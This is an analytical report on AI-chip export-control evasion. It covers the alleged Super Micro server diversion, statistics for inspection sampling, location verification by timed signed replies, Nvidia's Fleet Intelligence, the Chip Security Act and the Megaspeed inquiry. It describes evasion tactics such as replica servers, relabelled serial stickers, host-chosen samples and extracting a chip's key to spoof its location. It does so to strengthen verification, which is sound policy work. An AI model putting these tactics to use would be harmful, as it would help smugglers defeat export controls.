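Even a genuine lease would have been weak evidence, because it shows that a company may occupy a building but gives little information about the power and cooling available there. At up to 10 kilowatts each, the roughly 1,800 servers from the spring of 2025 would have needed about 18 megawatts, well above the 10 megawatts at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny. The full $2.5 billion worth of servers would have needed close to 90 megawatts. Very few buildings in any Southeast Asian country could have taken that load, and Super Micro could have asked their landlords and electricity suppliers, who would have known about it. In OBON's case,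 a press release from May 2024 had described a small data centre in Bangkok.

The auditors should have asked the same question about where the servers were stored. AI chips lose value quickly, and a customer that has spent half a billion dollars on them in three weeks normally wants them running. There can be innocent reasons to keep servers in boxes for months, such as a delayed building or grid connection, but an auditor can ask to see the unfinished building. By accepting a warehouse as a plausible location, the auditors would have made the replicas much harder to detect, because machines in a working data centre would have had to be switched on.

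### The Commerce Department's inspection

According to Bloomberg, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1 several days after the August audit. The request was still in force when the court unsealed the indictment. In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification to check whether Company-1 still had the servers. By then the visit could not have stopped new sales, but it could have produced evidence about earlier ones.

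The defendants allegedly reused some of the dummies from August. Before the visit, Sun and another broker unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. During the inspection, Sun allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer about servers that had already gone to China, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

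It's uncertain whether the dummy servers deceived the inspectors. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, wrote that the defendants used them to fool the department's audit. Super Micro's chief executive also claimed, in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026), that the scheme had deceived federal authorities. But the Department of Justice calls it only "an attempt to pass an inspection". BIS had distrusted Company-1 for months by then, and an officer who suspects fraud may have good reason not to reveal it during a visit. The December visit shows that the conspirators thought replicas might satisfy an official, but it doesn't establish that they did.

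Prosecutors have not explained publicly what first exposed the scheme. The BIS request came so soon after the August audit that the audit may have prompted it, perhaps because somebody at Super Micro reported a doubt. BIS could equally have been investigating already. In the Thai case of March 2026, the seller and the chip maker reportedly tipped off law enforcement, but the Justice Department did not mention such a tip in its announcement about Company-1. It is also unclear who owned the warehouse cameras and when investigators obtained the recordings. Some of this may emerge at Liaw's trial.

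### Pleas and denials

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods from the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. The original indictment had charged each defendant with only the first three, according to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027. His plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did.

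Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro for documents that the lawyer argued might help the defence. Reports about Chang conflict. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that authorities said he was still at large, while Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty. Constantin later reported that he has not appeared in court.

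### Super Micro's account of itself

Super Micro is not a defendant. On the day the charges became public, it announced in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it had put Liaw and Chang on leave and dropped Sun as a contractor. Liaw left the board the next day. Liang described the company as the victim of elaborate schemes that had deceived its compliance team.

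Two independent directors then led a review, with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the forensic accountants AlixPartners. They examined the sales in the indictment and sales to a selection of other customers who had bought restricted products. In August 2026, Supermicro (2026) announced that the review had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged diversion, and had not found that the company "directly sold" controlled products to known restricted parties.

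These findings are narrower than they sound. "Current" excludes Liaw, who had left. The second finding is consistent with the indictment, which alleges that the servers reached China through Company-1 and does not allege that Super Micro sold them there directly. The company also disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development, dismissing some, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. It has not said whether any of them had dealt with Company-1. In May, Liang had told investors that nobody at the company was involved apart from those named in the indictment.

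Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, notes that the August announcement left out the grand jury subpoena and the detention of four Super Micro employees for questioning in Taiwan the previous month. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, has also demanded documents about customers, including Company-1. Super Micro says it is cooperating. Whether the company was purely a victim is partly a legal question, because US export rules can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, and Liaw was much more senior than most employees.

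An earlier review also found nothing. In 2024 Super Micro's auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned, saying it could no longer rely on management's statements, and the board asked a new director to investigate. She reviewed 11 export transactions that Ernst & Young had pointed out. *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that she found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around the export rules or knew that products might be diverted. Prosecutors date the scheme from about October 2023, so it was allegedly running at the time of her review. The 11 transactions may not have involved Company-1, or some may have involved it but had their papers in order.

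### When the seller's own people take part

An insider can find out which documents a seller's compliance team wants, when an audit is due and how worried the auditors are, whereas a front company has to guess what the team will ask for. Prosecutors say the defendants used encrypted messages to discuss keeping the scheme from the compliance team, and Liaw and Chang could see that team's work from inside the company.

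Liaw also had unusual standing at Super Micro. He founded the company in 1993 with Liang, who is still chief executive, and Liang's wife, who is still on the board. He resigned in 2018 after an internal investigation connected with the company's accounts, returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. Refusing an order that a founder supports may put a compliance officer's job at risk more than refusing an unknown reseller would, particularly as Company-1 was at one point Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer.

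The company has since appointed a chief compliance officer, who reports to the general counsel, who reports to the chief executive. This arrangement is common, but the chief executive is still responsible for sales, and a hold reduces revenue immediately, while a diversion may never be discovered. Super Micro could require its independent directors to approve lifting any hold on a large customer. They would see the same false papers but have less reason to want the sale. For serious doubts, referring the order to BIS would be better still, because the sales department could not influence the agency's decision.

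### How many servers to check

Inspectors rarely have time to examine every machine, so they take a sample. Suppose that a customer should have a large stock of servers, that 10% of them are missing, and that a replica stands in for each missing one. An inspector picks 30 at random. Each pick has a 90% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 30 are genuine is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4%. The chance of picking at least one replica is therefore:

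1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

This is a good result for a small sample, but it assumes that the inspector recognises a replica on seeing one. If the inspector recognises only one replica in ten, each pick has a 10% chance of being a replica and then a 10% chance of giving it away, or 1% in all:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

The chance of detection has fallen from 96% to 26%, although the inspector still checks 30 servers. To get back to 96%, the inspector would have to check about 315. If the inspector could recognise half the replicas, checking 30 would give a 79% chance.

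Company-1's warehouses would have posed a different problem, because prosecutors suggest that all the real servers were gone. If every machine is a replica and the inspector recognises one in ten, the formula again gives about 96% for 30 checks, but that figure is misleading because it treats the checks as independent. The replicas probably resembled one another closely, and the inspector would have used the same method on all of them. An inspector who reads stickers and is deceived by the first machine will also be deceived by the thirtieth, so the chance of detection stays near 10% however many machines are checked.

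The sample also has to be random. When 90% of the stock is genuine, a host who chooses the 30 servers can easily pick 30 genuine ones, and the chance of detection falls to zero.

### Counting boxes and switching servers on

The obvious way to recognise a replica is to try to run it. The table compares four checks on the roughly 1,800 servers that $510 million might have bought. The costs are illustrative. They assume $1,000 a day per inspector and exclude travel, which is the same for all four checks.

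| Check | What it would catch | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count all the boxes | Missing boxes | 1 day of work: $1,000 |
| Read the serial-number stickers on 30 servers | Missing, wrong or repeated numbers | A quarter of a day: $250 |
| Open 30 cases and look inside | Empty cases and the wrong parts | 2 days of work: $2,000 |
| Power up 30 servers and read the chips' identifiers | Machines without the chips the seller shipped | 8 days of work, plus $10,000 for power and equipment: $18,000 |

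The last check costs 18 times as much as counting boxes, but less than 0.004% of the price of the servers. An inspector could also start by switching on one server, which would expose the fraud in about an hour if every server in the warehouse is a replica. If only 10% are replicas, switching on 30 servers chosen at random gives the inspector a 96% chance of finding at least one.

An inspector needs more than a successful start-up to confirm a server's identity. Nvidia's data-centre chips report their serial numbers through standard software, and the seller can compare these with its record of which chips went into each machine. The inspector has to run that software independently of the host, because a cheap computer inside a convincing case could display copied numbers. Newer chips can also sign a reply with a secret key stored in the hardware, and that key is far harder to copy than a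 sticker.

The main obstacles are probably practical rather than financial. A warehouse may lack the power supply for a 10-kilowatt machine, an export officer may not know how to operate one, and BIS has few officers to send. A working data centre already has power and the test takes minutes, but a cloud firm may reasonably object to a stranger connecting equipment to machines that hold its customers' data. Even a perfect test shows only that the chips were there that day, and a buyer could ship them elsewhere the following week. Location verification is supposed to close this gap by providing remote evidence of where the chips are.

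### Who arranges the visit

An inspection provides independent evidence only to the extent that the host does not control it. In this case, the people under inspection allegedly influenced nearly all of it. Company-1 rented the warehouse, Chang helped manage access and choose an auditor, and the man who hosted the December visit had just finished preparing the dummies. Advance warning of the visit gave him time to prepare them.

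Surprise visits would help, but they are difficult to arrange abroad. A US officer has no right to enter a warehouse in Southeast Asia without the consent of its owner or the local government. Honest operators also need some notice to arrange an escort and protect their tenants' information. BIS can put a company that it cannot verify on a public list, which makes other exporters wary of it. Refusing a visit can therefore hurt a company's business, but a host with good replicas has no need to refuse.

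The inspector can agree to a date but keep the other details secret. The host would learn which serial numbers to produce only when the inspector arrived, and would then have an hour or two to get those machines running. If a customer claims to have several sites, separate teams could visit them on the same day so that the customer couldn't reuse the same staged servers at each one. Inspectors could also ask for the previous week's gate records and camera footage, which in December would have shown two men with a hair dryer.

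Before delivery, the seller can write into the contract that the sale depends on access to the machines for an auditor whom the sales department neither chooses nor supervises. After delivery, the seller's main leverage is the customer's next order. Super Micro had a great deal of this leverage because Company-1 kept ordering more servers, but Super Micro gave it up each time it lifted a hold.

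## Proving where a chip is: location verification

Location verification would let a seller or a government run part of the inspector's power-up test over a network, as often as it wanted. Much of its appeal comes from the shortage of inspectors. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS has such limited resources that it has found cracking down on smuggling almost impossible.

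AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues against satellite positioning because GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and an operator can feed a receiver false ones. Most proposals instead measure how long a reply takes to arrive.

### Timing a signed reply

The exchange has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location, usually called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
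2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Since the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature prevents another computer near the server from answering on the chip's behalf. The server also uses only its own clock, so the chip's owner would gain nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

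No signal travels faster than light, and this one has to go out and back. If *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* the round-trip time, the chip's distance *d* from the server is limited by:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds, it is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km away. A more cautious calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, in case part of the route is a radio link, and gives a limit of 1,500 km. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point, so the chip is not there on either assumption.

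Routing the chip's signals through another country adds delay, which makes the chip look farther from Singapore. The owner can't remove delay to make it look nearer. This is why *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a design paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, describes the method as harder to falsify than GPS, though much less precise.

A slow reply proves far less about a chip's location than a fast one. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds puts the chip within 4,500 km of Singapore on the cautious calculation, an area that includes Jakarta and most of China. The chip may be in Jakarta on a poor connection. Replies are also delayed because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs a little time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit, so an honest operator can fail to prove where its chips are.

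The remedy is to put servers close to where chips are supposed to be. Bangkok is roughly 800 km from the nearest part of China, so a chip that answers a Bangkok server in under 5 milliseconds cannot be in China, and a chip in Bangkok should easily reply that fast. Ruling out China is harder for chips in Hanoi, because the border is only about 140 km away and the reply would have to arrive in less than a millisecond. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, because the chip must be within the distance that each reply time allows.

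### How precise and how expensive

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). TechSpot cites Tim Fist, a former engineer, who expects the method to identify the country a chip is in.

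Either would usually be enough to show that a chip is outside mainland China, but may not be enough for the November 2026 rules, under which exports to Singapore and Malaysia both need a licence. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is less than 20 miles from the centre of Singapore. If BIS licensed a chip for one country and the owner moved it to the other, the timing might not reveal the move.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that verification software needing no new hardware would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which is less than the price of four of the servers in the Earthmade case. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), CSET found in September 2026 that using signals from the chips was also the cheapest of the options in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress. Neither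 estimate can include much for resisting determined attacks, since nobody has yet run such a system against smugglers with a lot of money at stake.

### What the method depends on

The signature identifies the chip only if nobody else has its key. Someone who extracted the key could use it in another device close to the server while the chip itself ran elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) warns that this may be possible for an adversary with physical access to the chip, which any smuggler has. It proposes recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. In small-scale tests, the prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. This is promising, but a working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, even as they aged.

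The servers must also be trustworthy. A server's operator could report a shorter time than the server measured, making the chip seem closer than it was. Using several servers under separate control makes this harder but adds cost.

The chip must also be running and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that delay-based checks reveal little during shipping and warehousing, before the chips are installed. Neither the replicas in the Super Micro case nor genuine servers in sealed boxes could have signed a reply, so an official in Washington would have seen no answer from either.

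If a smuggler keeps a chip off the network, the government gets no reply from it rather than a wrong location, and chips stop replying for many innocent reasons. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government expects replies from 100,000 chips, of which 500 have been diverted and kept offline and another 2,000 are off on a given day for repairs, moves or network faults. Only a fifth of the silent chips are diverted. If nine-tenths of the others are back online within a month, 200 of them remain silent alongside the 500 diverted chips, so about 71% of the silent chips are now diverted. A long silence is therefore probably much better evidence of diversion than a short one, but somebody still has to investigate it. IAPS suggests using delay checks as a first filter, with video or site inspections where something looks wrong.

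Even a perfect location check does not show who is using the chip, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out about Nvidia's own tool. Lawful chips rented to a concealed user would pass every check.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced software of this general kind in December 2025. It presented the software as an opt-in service that customers would install to monitor the condition and use of their chips, not as an enforcement tool. But TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the software would also estimate location from chip data and from how long communication with Nvidia's servers takes. Nvidia planned to enable this first on its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

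The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server reads data from the chips, without altering the server's settings, and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. The program's source code is public, so customers can check what it collects. A separate function, attestation, tests whether a chip is genuine and whether anyone has tampered with its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The chip's measurements are signed with a certificate on the device, and Nvidia's servers compare them with the expected values daily or on demand.

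Attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Owners of H100s and H200s, which belong to the older Hopper generation, can list them in Fleet Intelligence but can't get the signed proof from it. Most of the prosecutions described above involve H100s and H200s, and many of these chips will be in use for years.

Nvidia's technical description also doesn't mention a timed challenge like the one described above. The signature and the timing need to be part of the same exchange. If the software measures network delay separately, the result shows the location of whichever computer answered, and a signature the chip produced earlier in the day can't confirm that the chip was there. Nvidia may combine the two in a way it hasn't described. TecnoAndroid reports that the company hasn't specified how it will verify location during audits.

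For its first months the service was entirely voluntary, which limited its value against smuggling because smugglers would not join. In early November 2026, *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a Russian article citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud firms in Southeast Asia would have to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferential access to scarce chips. It was unclear whether existing partners would also have to join. According to the article, the system did not automatically send locations to Nvidia.

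On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers itself after delivery. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date.

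A hundred thousand chips is a fairly small number in this market. By the earlier rough estimate, Company-1 could have bought nearly 8,900 servers for $2.5 billion, and those would have held about 70,000 chips. The requirement also leaves out buyers who are not cloud firms, and a server that goes from a reseller to China through a freight company may never reach a customer who has to enrol it. To find those servers, Nvidia would have to compare the chips that report to it with all the chips it has sold, and ask about the ones that don't report.

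### A registry of owners

A chip registry would make that comparison possible. It would be a central list of each chip's serial number, owner and expected location, and owners would have to report any sale or move. *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining a registry with delay checks because they provide different information.

| Method | What it can establish | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
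| Timed, signed reply | A working chip is within a certain distance of a server | Chips in transit, in storage or off the network |
| Ownership registry | Who is supposed to have the chip, and where | Owners may report falsely or not at all |
| Site visit | The machines are there that day | Expense, and staging by the host |
| Remote video inspection | Machines appear to be in a particular room | Easier to stage than a visit, for instance with AI-generated video |

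A registry by itself is another set of documents. If Earthmade had registered its 27 servers to the Malaysian company named on its compliance form, the entry would have looked as valid as the form. A registry would still have given officials a list of machines to look for, and it would work for older chips that cannot sign anything. It becomes considerably more useful when combined with delay checks on suitable chips. The 27 servers should have held 216 chips, all from one reseller and registered to one customer. If none had responded to the checks for two months, BIS would have had a specific reason to ask Malaysia about them, without needing the bank records or emails.

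However, honest owners would make mistakes. Companies resell used servers, swap faulty chips and go bankrupt, and a registry that nobody corrects would soon produce false alarms. The registry would also be valuable to a thief or a foreign intelligence service, since it would show who has the most advanced computing equipment and where they keep it. The case is probably strongest for registering only large purchases of the most powerful chips, although a smuggler could respond by splitting orders.

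### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties, including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced a House version. A House committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a revised text on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee quotes Huizenga saying the bill had benefited from technical help from the administration and comments from industry.

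An August draft of the bill from the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a location verification mechanism on covered chips before their export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The department would have to rely on technology that was "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Companies with permission to export would also have to notify the government of certain problems. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard in December 2026, says chipmakers would have to report suspicions that their chips had reached prohibited users.

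The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the timed reply as one acceptable method, not a requirement. Another is certification by US-headquartered companies that they keep continuous and secure control of the chips, and Commerce could approve other methods that give "significant confidence". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the options in the later bill as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals.

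The choice among these options will largely determine what the law achieves. A signed statement from a large US cloud firm about its own data centre may be reliable, because the firm has a lot to lose. If Commerce accepted similar statements from little-known resellers, it would be relying on the kind of evidence that allegedly failed in the Earthmade case. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, found that the 2025 draft also did not specify how to verify location after someone had compromised the protected part of the chip, or what would happen to users who sent false data.

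The bill came close to passing in late 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the bill had changed very little in the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

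Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. Infobae reports that it would require licences to operate advanced processors, and that each processor would have to confirm its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act would only locate a diverted chip and would not let anyone turn it off.

### Backdoors, feasibility and privacy

Nvidia's best-known objection is to proposals for remote shut-off. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It argued that hackers could exploit them and that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. This is a strong argument against remote shut-off, because an attacker who found the command could disable hospitals' or banks' computers as well as smugglers'. It is much weaker against a signed reply, which needs no command that changes how the chip works, although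 any new software can still contain a flaw. CSIS notes that the 2025 draft would require the commerce secretary to ensure that the mechanisms introduced no exploitable vulnerabilities, and that the draft postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, cites Nvidia's statement that software-based verification is "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already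 run on H100s. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips.

Google's example is of limited help, because Google owns the buildings where its chips are kept and has no reason to falsify their location. Location checks can still fairly be called untested against a hostile owner. The trade associations proposed validating the technology at global scale before requiring it, but the Action Fund reasonably replies that nobody can do that without deploying it. Nvidia's new condition for foreign cloud firms could serve as the trial if the company publishes how many chips it located correctly and how many it lost track of.

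Nvidia has also questioned the need for tracking. Infobae reports that in an October 2026 statement to MIT Technology Review, the company called the known diversion of controlled products "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has. That comparison covers only the diversion that authorities and journalists have found, and location checks are meant to find more. However much is diverted, a system costing about $1 million would pay for itself if it stopped one order the size of Earthmade's 27 servers.

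In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, citing calls in the US Congress for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. A location check would cause little trouble for a licensed chip in China, since it would confirm that the chip was where the licence allowed. But a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm that a US-designed mechanism does nothing else. Nvidia's publication of the monitoring program's code helps, though it doesn't cover everything inside the chip. Testing by an outside laboratory acceptable to both sides would help more. CSIS warns that poorly designed controls could erode foreign trust in US chips generally. That would hurt sales to honest customers too.

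Honest customers also have a privacy concern, because a supplier or government that tracks their chips may learn about their business. The timed reply needs only a signature and a delay, and a location accurate to 20 miles reveals almost nothing about what goes on inside a data centre. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power consumption and how heavily each chip is used, which a supplier might use to work out how well a customer's business is doing. Nvidia says the program gathers only machine data, but most of that data isn't needed to prove location. Commerce could require the location result alone and leave the rest optional. For data centres that stay off the internet for security reasons, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to the bill's alternative of periodic on-site audits, which would require operators to let an inspector into the building.

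## Megaspeed: a cloud firm whose customers were in doubt

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in data centres across Southeast Asia. US officials suspect that some of its chips went on to China, which would normally break the export rules. Critics in Congress also object that Chinese companies used chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. That was largely lawful until November 2026, because the rules did not yet fully cover rented computing power. A location check would have settled whether chips had gone to China, but neither it nor a count of the chips would have shown who was using them.

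Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation but had not charged the company by late November 2026, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The investigation was still open on 3 December.

### The case by date

Megaspeed used to be 7Road International, part of a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. It separated from that business in 2023. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that businesswoman Alice Huang took a controlling stake the same year. Megaspeed then set up a Malaysian subsidiary, which soon bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in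 Sales*.

Bloomberg later searched Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. By November 2025 it had counted at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 chips, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. That is about $34,000 a chip, close to the price Earthmade allegedly paid, so the two figures are at least consistent.

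The Commerce and Justice departments gave their own account in a joint statement in mid-November 2026. The dates below come from the summary in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), except the last, which came a week later.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring finds suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
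| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singapore police visit the company and interview Alice Huang |
| Later, on a date not given | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in the month after government investigators asked Nvidia for its records. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attributes the decision to Megaspeed's conduct during inspections, but the timing suggests the request may have contributed.

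### Whether chips went to China

Nvidia had tried to inspect Megaspeed's deliveries. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's testimony that servers often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections. Huang said that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia check every box. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

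A refusal of this kind is a good reason to stop selling, even though it doesn't prove diversion, since a warehouse may hold another customer's goods. Nvidia could refuse the next order without knowing what was in the closed boxes. Super Micro's auditors had no such refusal to act on, because the customer allegedly let them in and showed them replicas.

Nvidia's public statements were more confident than its inspections justified. In November 2025, five months after the no-sell decision, Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He has also said that Nvidia repeatedly sampled data centres around the world, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Such samples are weak evidence about Megaspeed,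 where the inspectors could not freely choose what to sample. Huang now says that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but is still investigating.

Other visits have produced little public evidence. The two US departments have not said what their agents found in June 2025. Megaspeed says inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed-related hardware had left his country. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that his trade ministry, after months of work, had not yet established whether the Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had re-exported any. Malaysia began to require permits for such exports only in July 2025, so its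 permit records would not cover the two years before.

Neither Nvidia nor the two US departments has published a count of missing chips. In principle, investigators could produce one by establishing whether each imported chip is installed, in storage, with another local buyer or abroad. Customs data gives a rough total for the imports. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than it was using, and more than its declared data-centre capacity could support. If all 136,000 chips were H100s in eight-chip servers, they would need up to about 170 megawatts. Investigators could compare that figure with the electricity supplied to Megaspeed's sites.

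If unfinished buildings explain the gap, the gap should shrink as the buildings open. Comparing two counts made six months apart by the same method would therefore be more informative than either count alone.

On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. It has not disclosed how many it owns. The inventory will be convincing only if the lawyers start with the serial numbers of the chips that suppliers shipped. If they start with Megaspeed's own list, they won't notice that a chip is missing if the company left it off.

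### What trade records can and cannot catch

Journalists and researchers could study Megaspeed because import declarations in some countries can be searched, often through commercial services such as ImportGenius. Declarations typically list the importer, the supplier, the goods and their value, so they are useful for measuring how much a company buys and from whom. The New York Times used ImportGenius to trace most of the Malaysian subsidiary's early purchases to the American branch of a Chinese company that was already under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. Those sales may not have appeared in Nvidia's own order book, but Nvidia could have bought the same import data.

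Trade records are much less reliable for exports, because a smuggler has every reason to mislabel the goods. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, equal to roughly 0.3% of Megaspeed's reported imports, and C4ADS does not attribute them to Megaspeed in its summary. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and considers its total almost certainly too low, so the small figure doesn't rule out large-scale diversion.

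Records from the place where the chips end up can fill part of this gap. In November 2026 Bloomberg found a loan filing in which Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese firm, had offered an Nvidia GB300 rack as collateral. The rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, was at a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Bloomberg entered the serial number from the filing into a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack. Such equipment has always needed a US licence to go to China.

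Shanghai Shuoyao says that it was one of Megaspeed's service providers and that the two companies had only ordinary commercial dealings. Megaspeed had used pictures of the Shanghai project in a 2024 presentation to investors without saying it was in China. But Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* points out that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent chips there. The filing shows that one rack reached a site with links to Megaspeed, but not who took it there.

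Gigabyte probably has a record of who first bought the rack, but it declined to tell Bloomberg. US investigators can demand that record and then trace the serial number from buyer to buyer. This would be slow if each company keeps its own files, but investigators would at least be tracing a machine already found in China, while an inspector in Southeast Asia doesn't know whether a machine is missing at all.

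### Whether the remaining chips served Chinese companies

The basic fact behind the second suspicion is hardly disputed. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed leased Nvidia capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites, and an Nvidia spokesperson said that Megaspeed's services fell within permitted cloud activity. It remains unclear how much capacity Chinese customers used and how much control they had over the machines.

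Site visits and customs records could not resolve those questions, and the supplier's sales records trace the hardware only as far as Megaspeed. The best evidence so far comes from Megaspeed's internal files, which Reuters described on 1 December 2026. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* describes 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion, including equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans.

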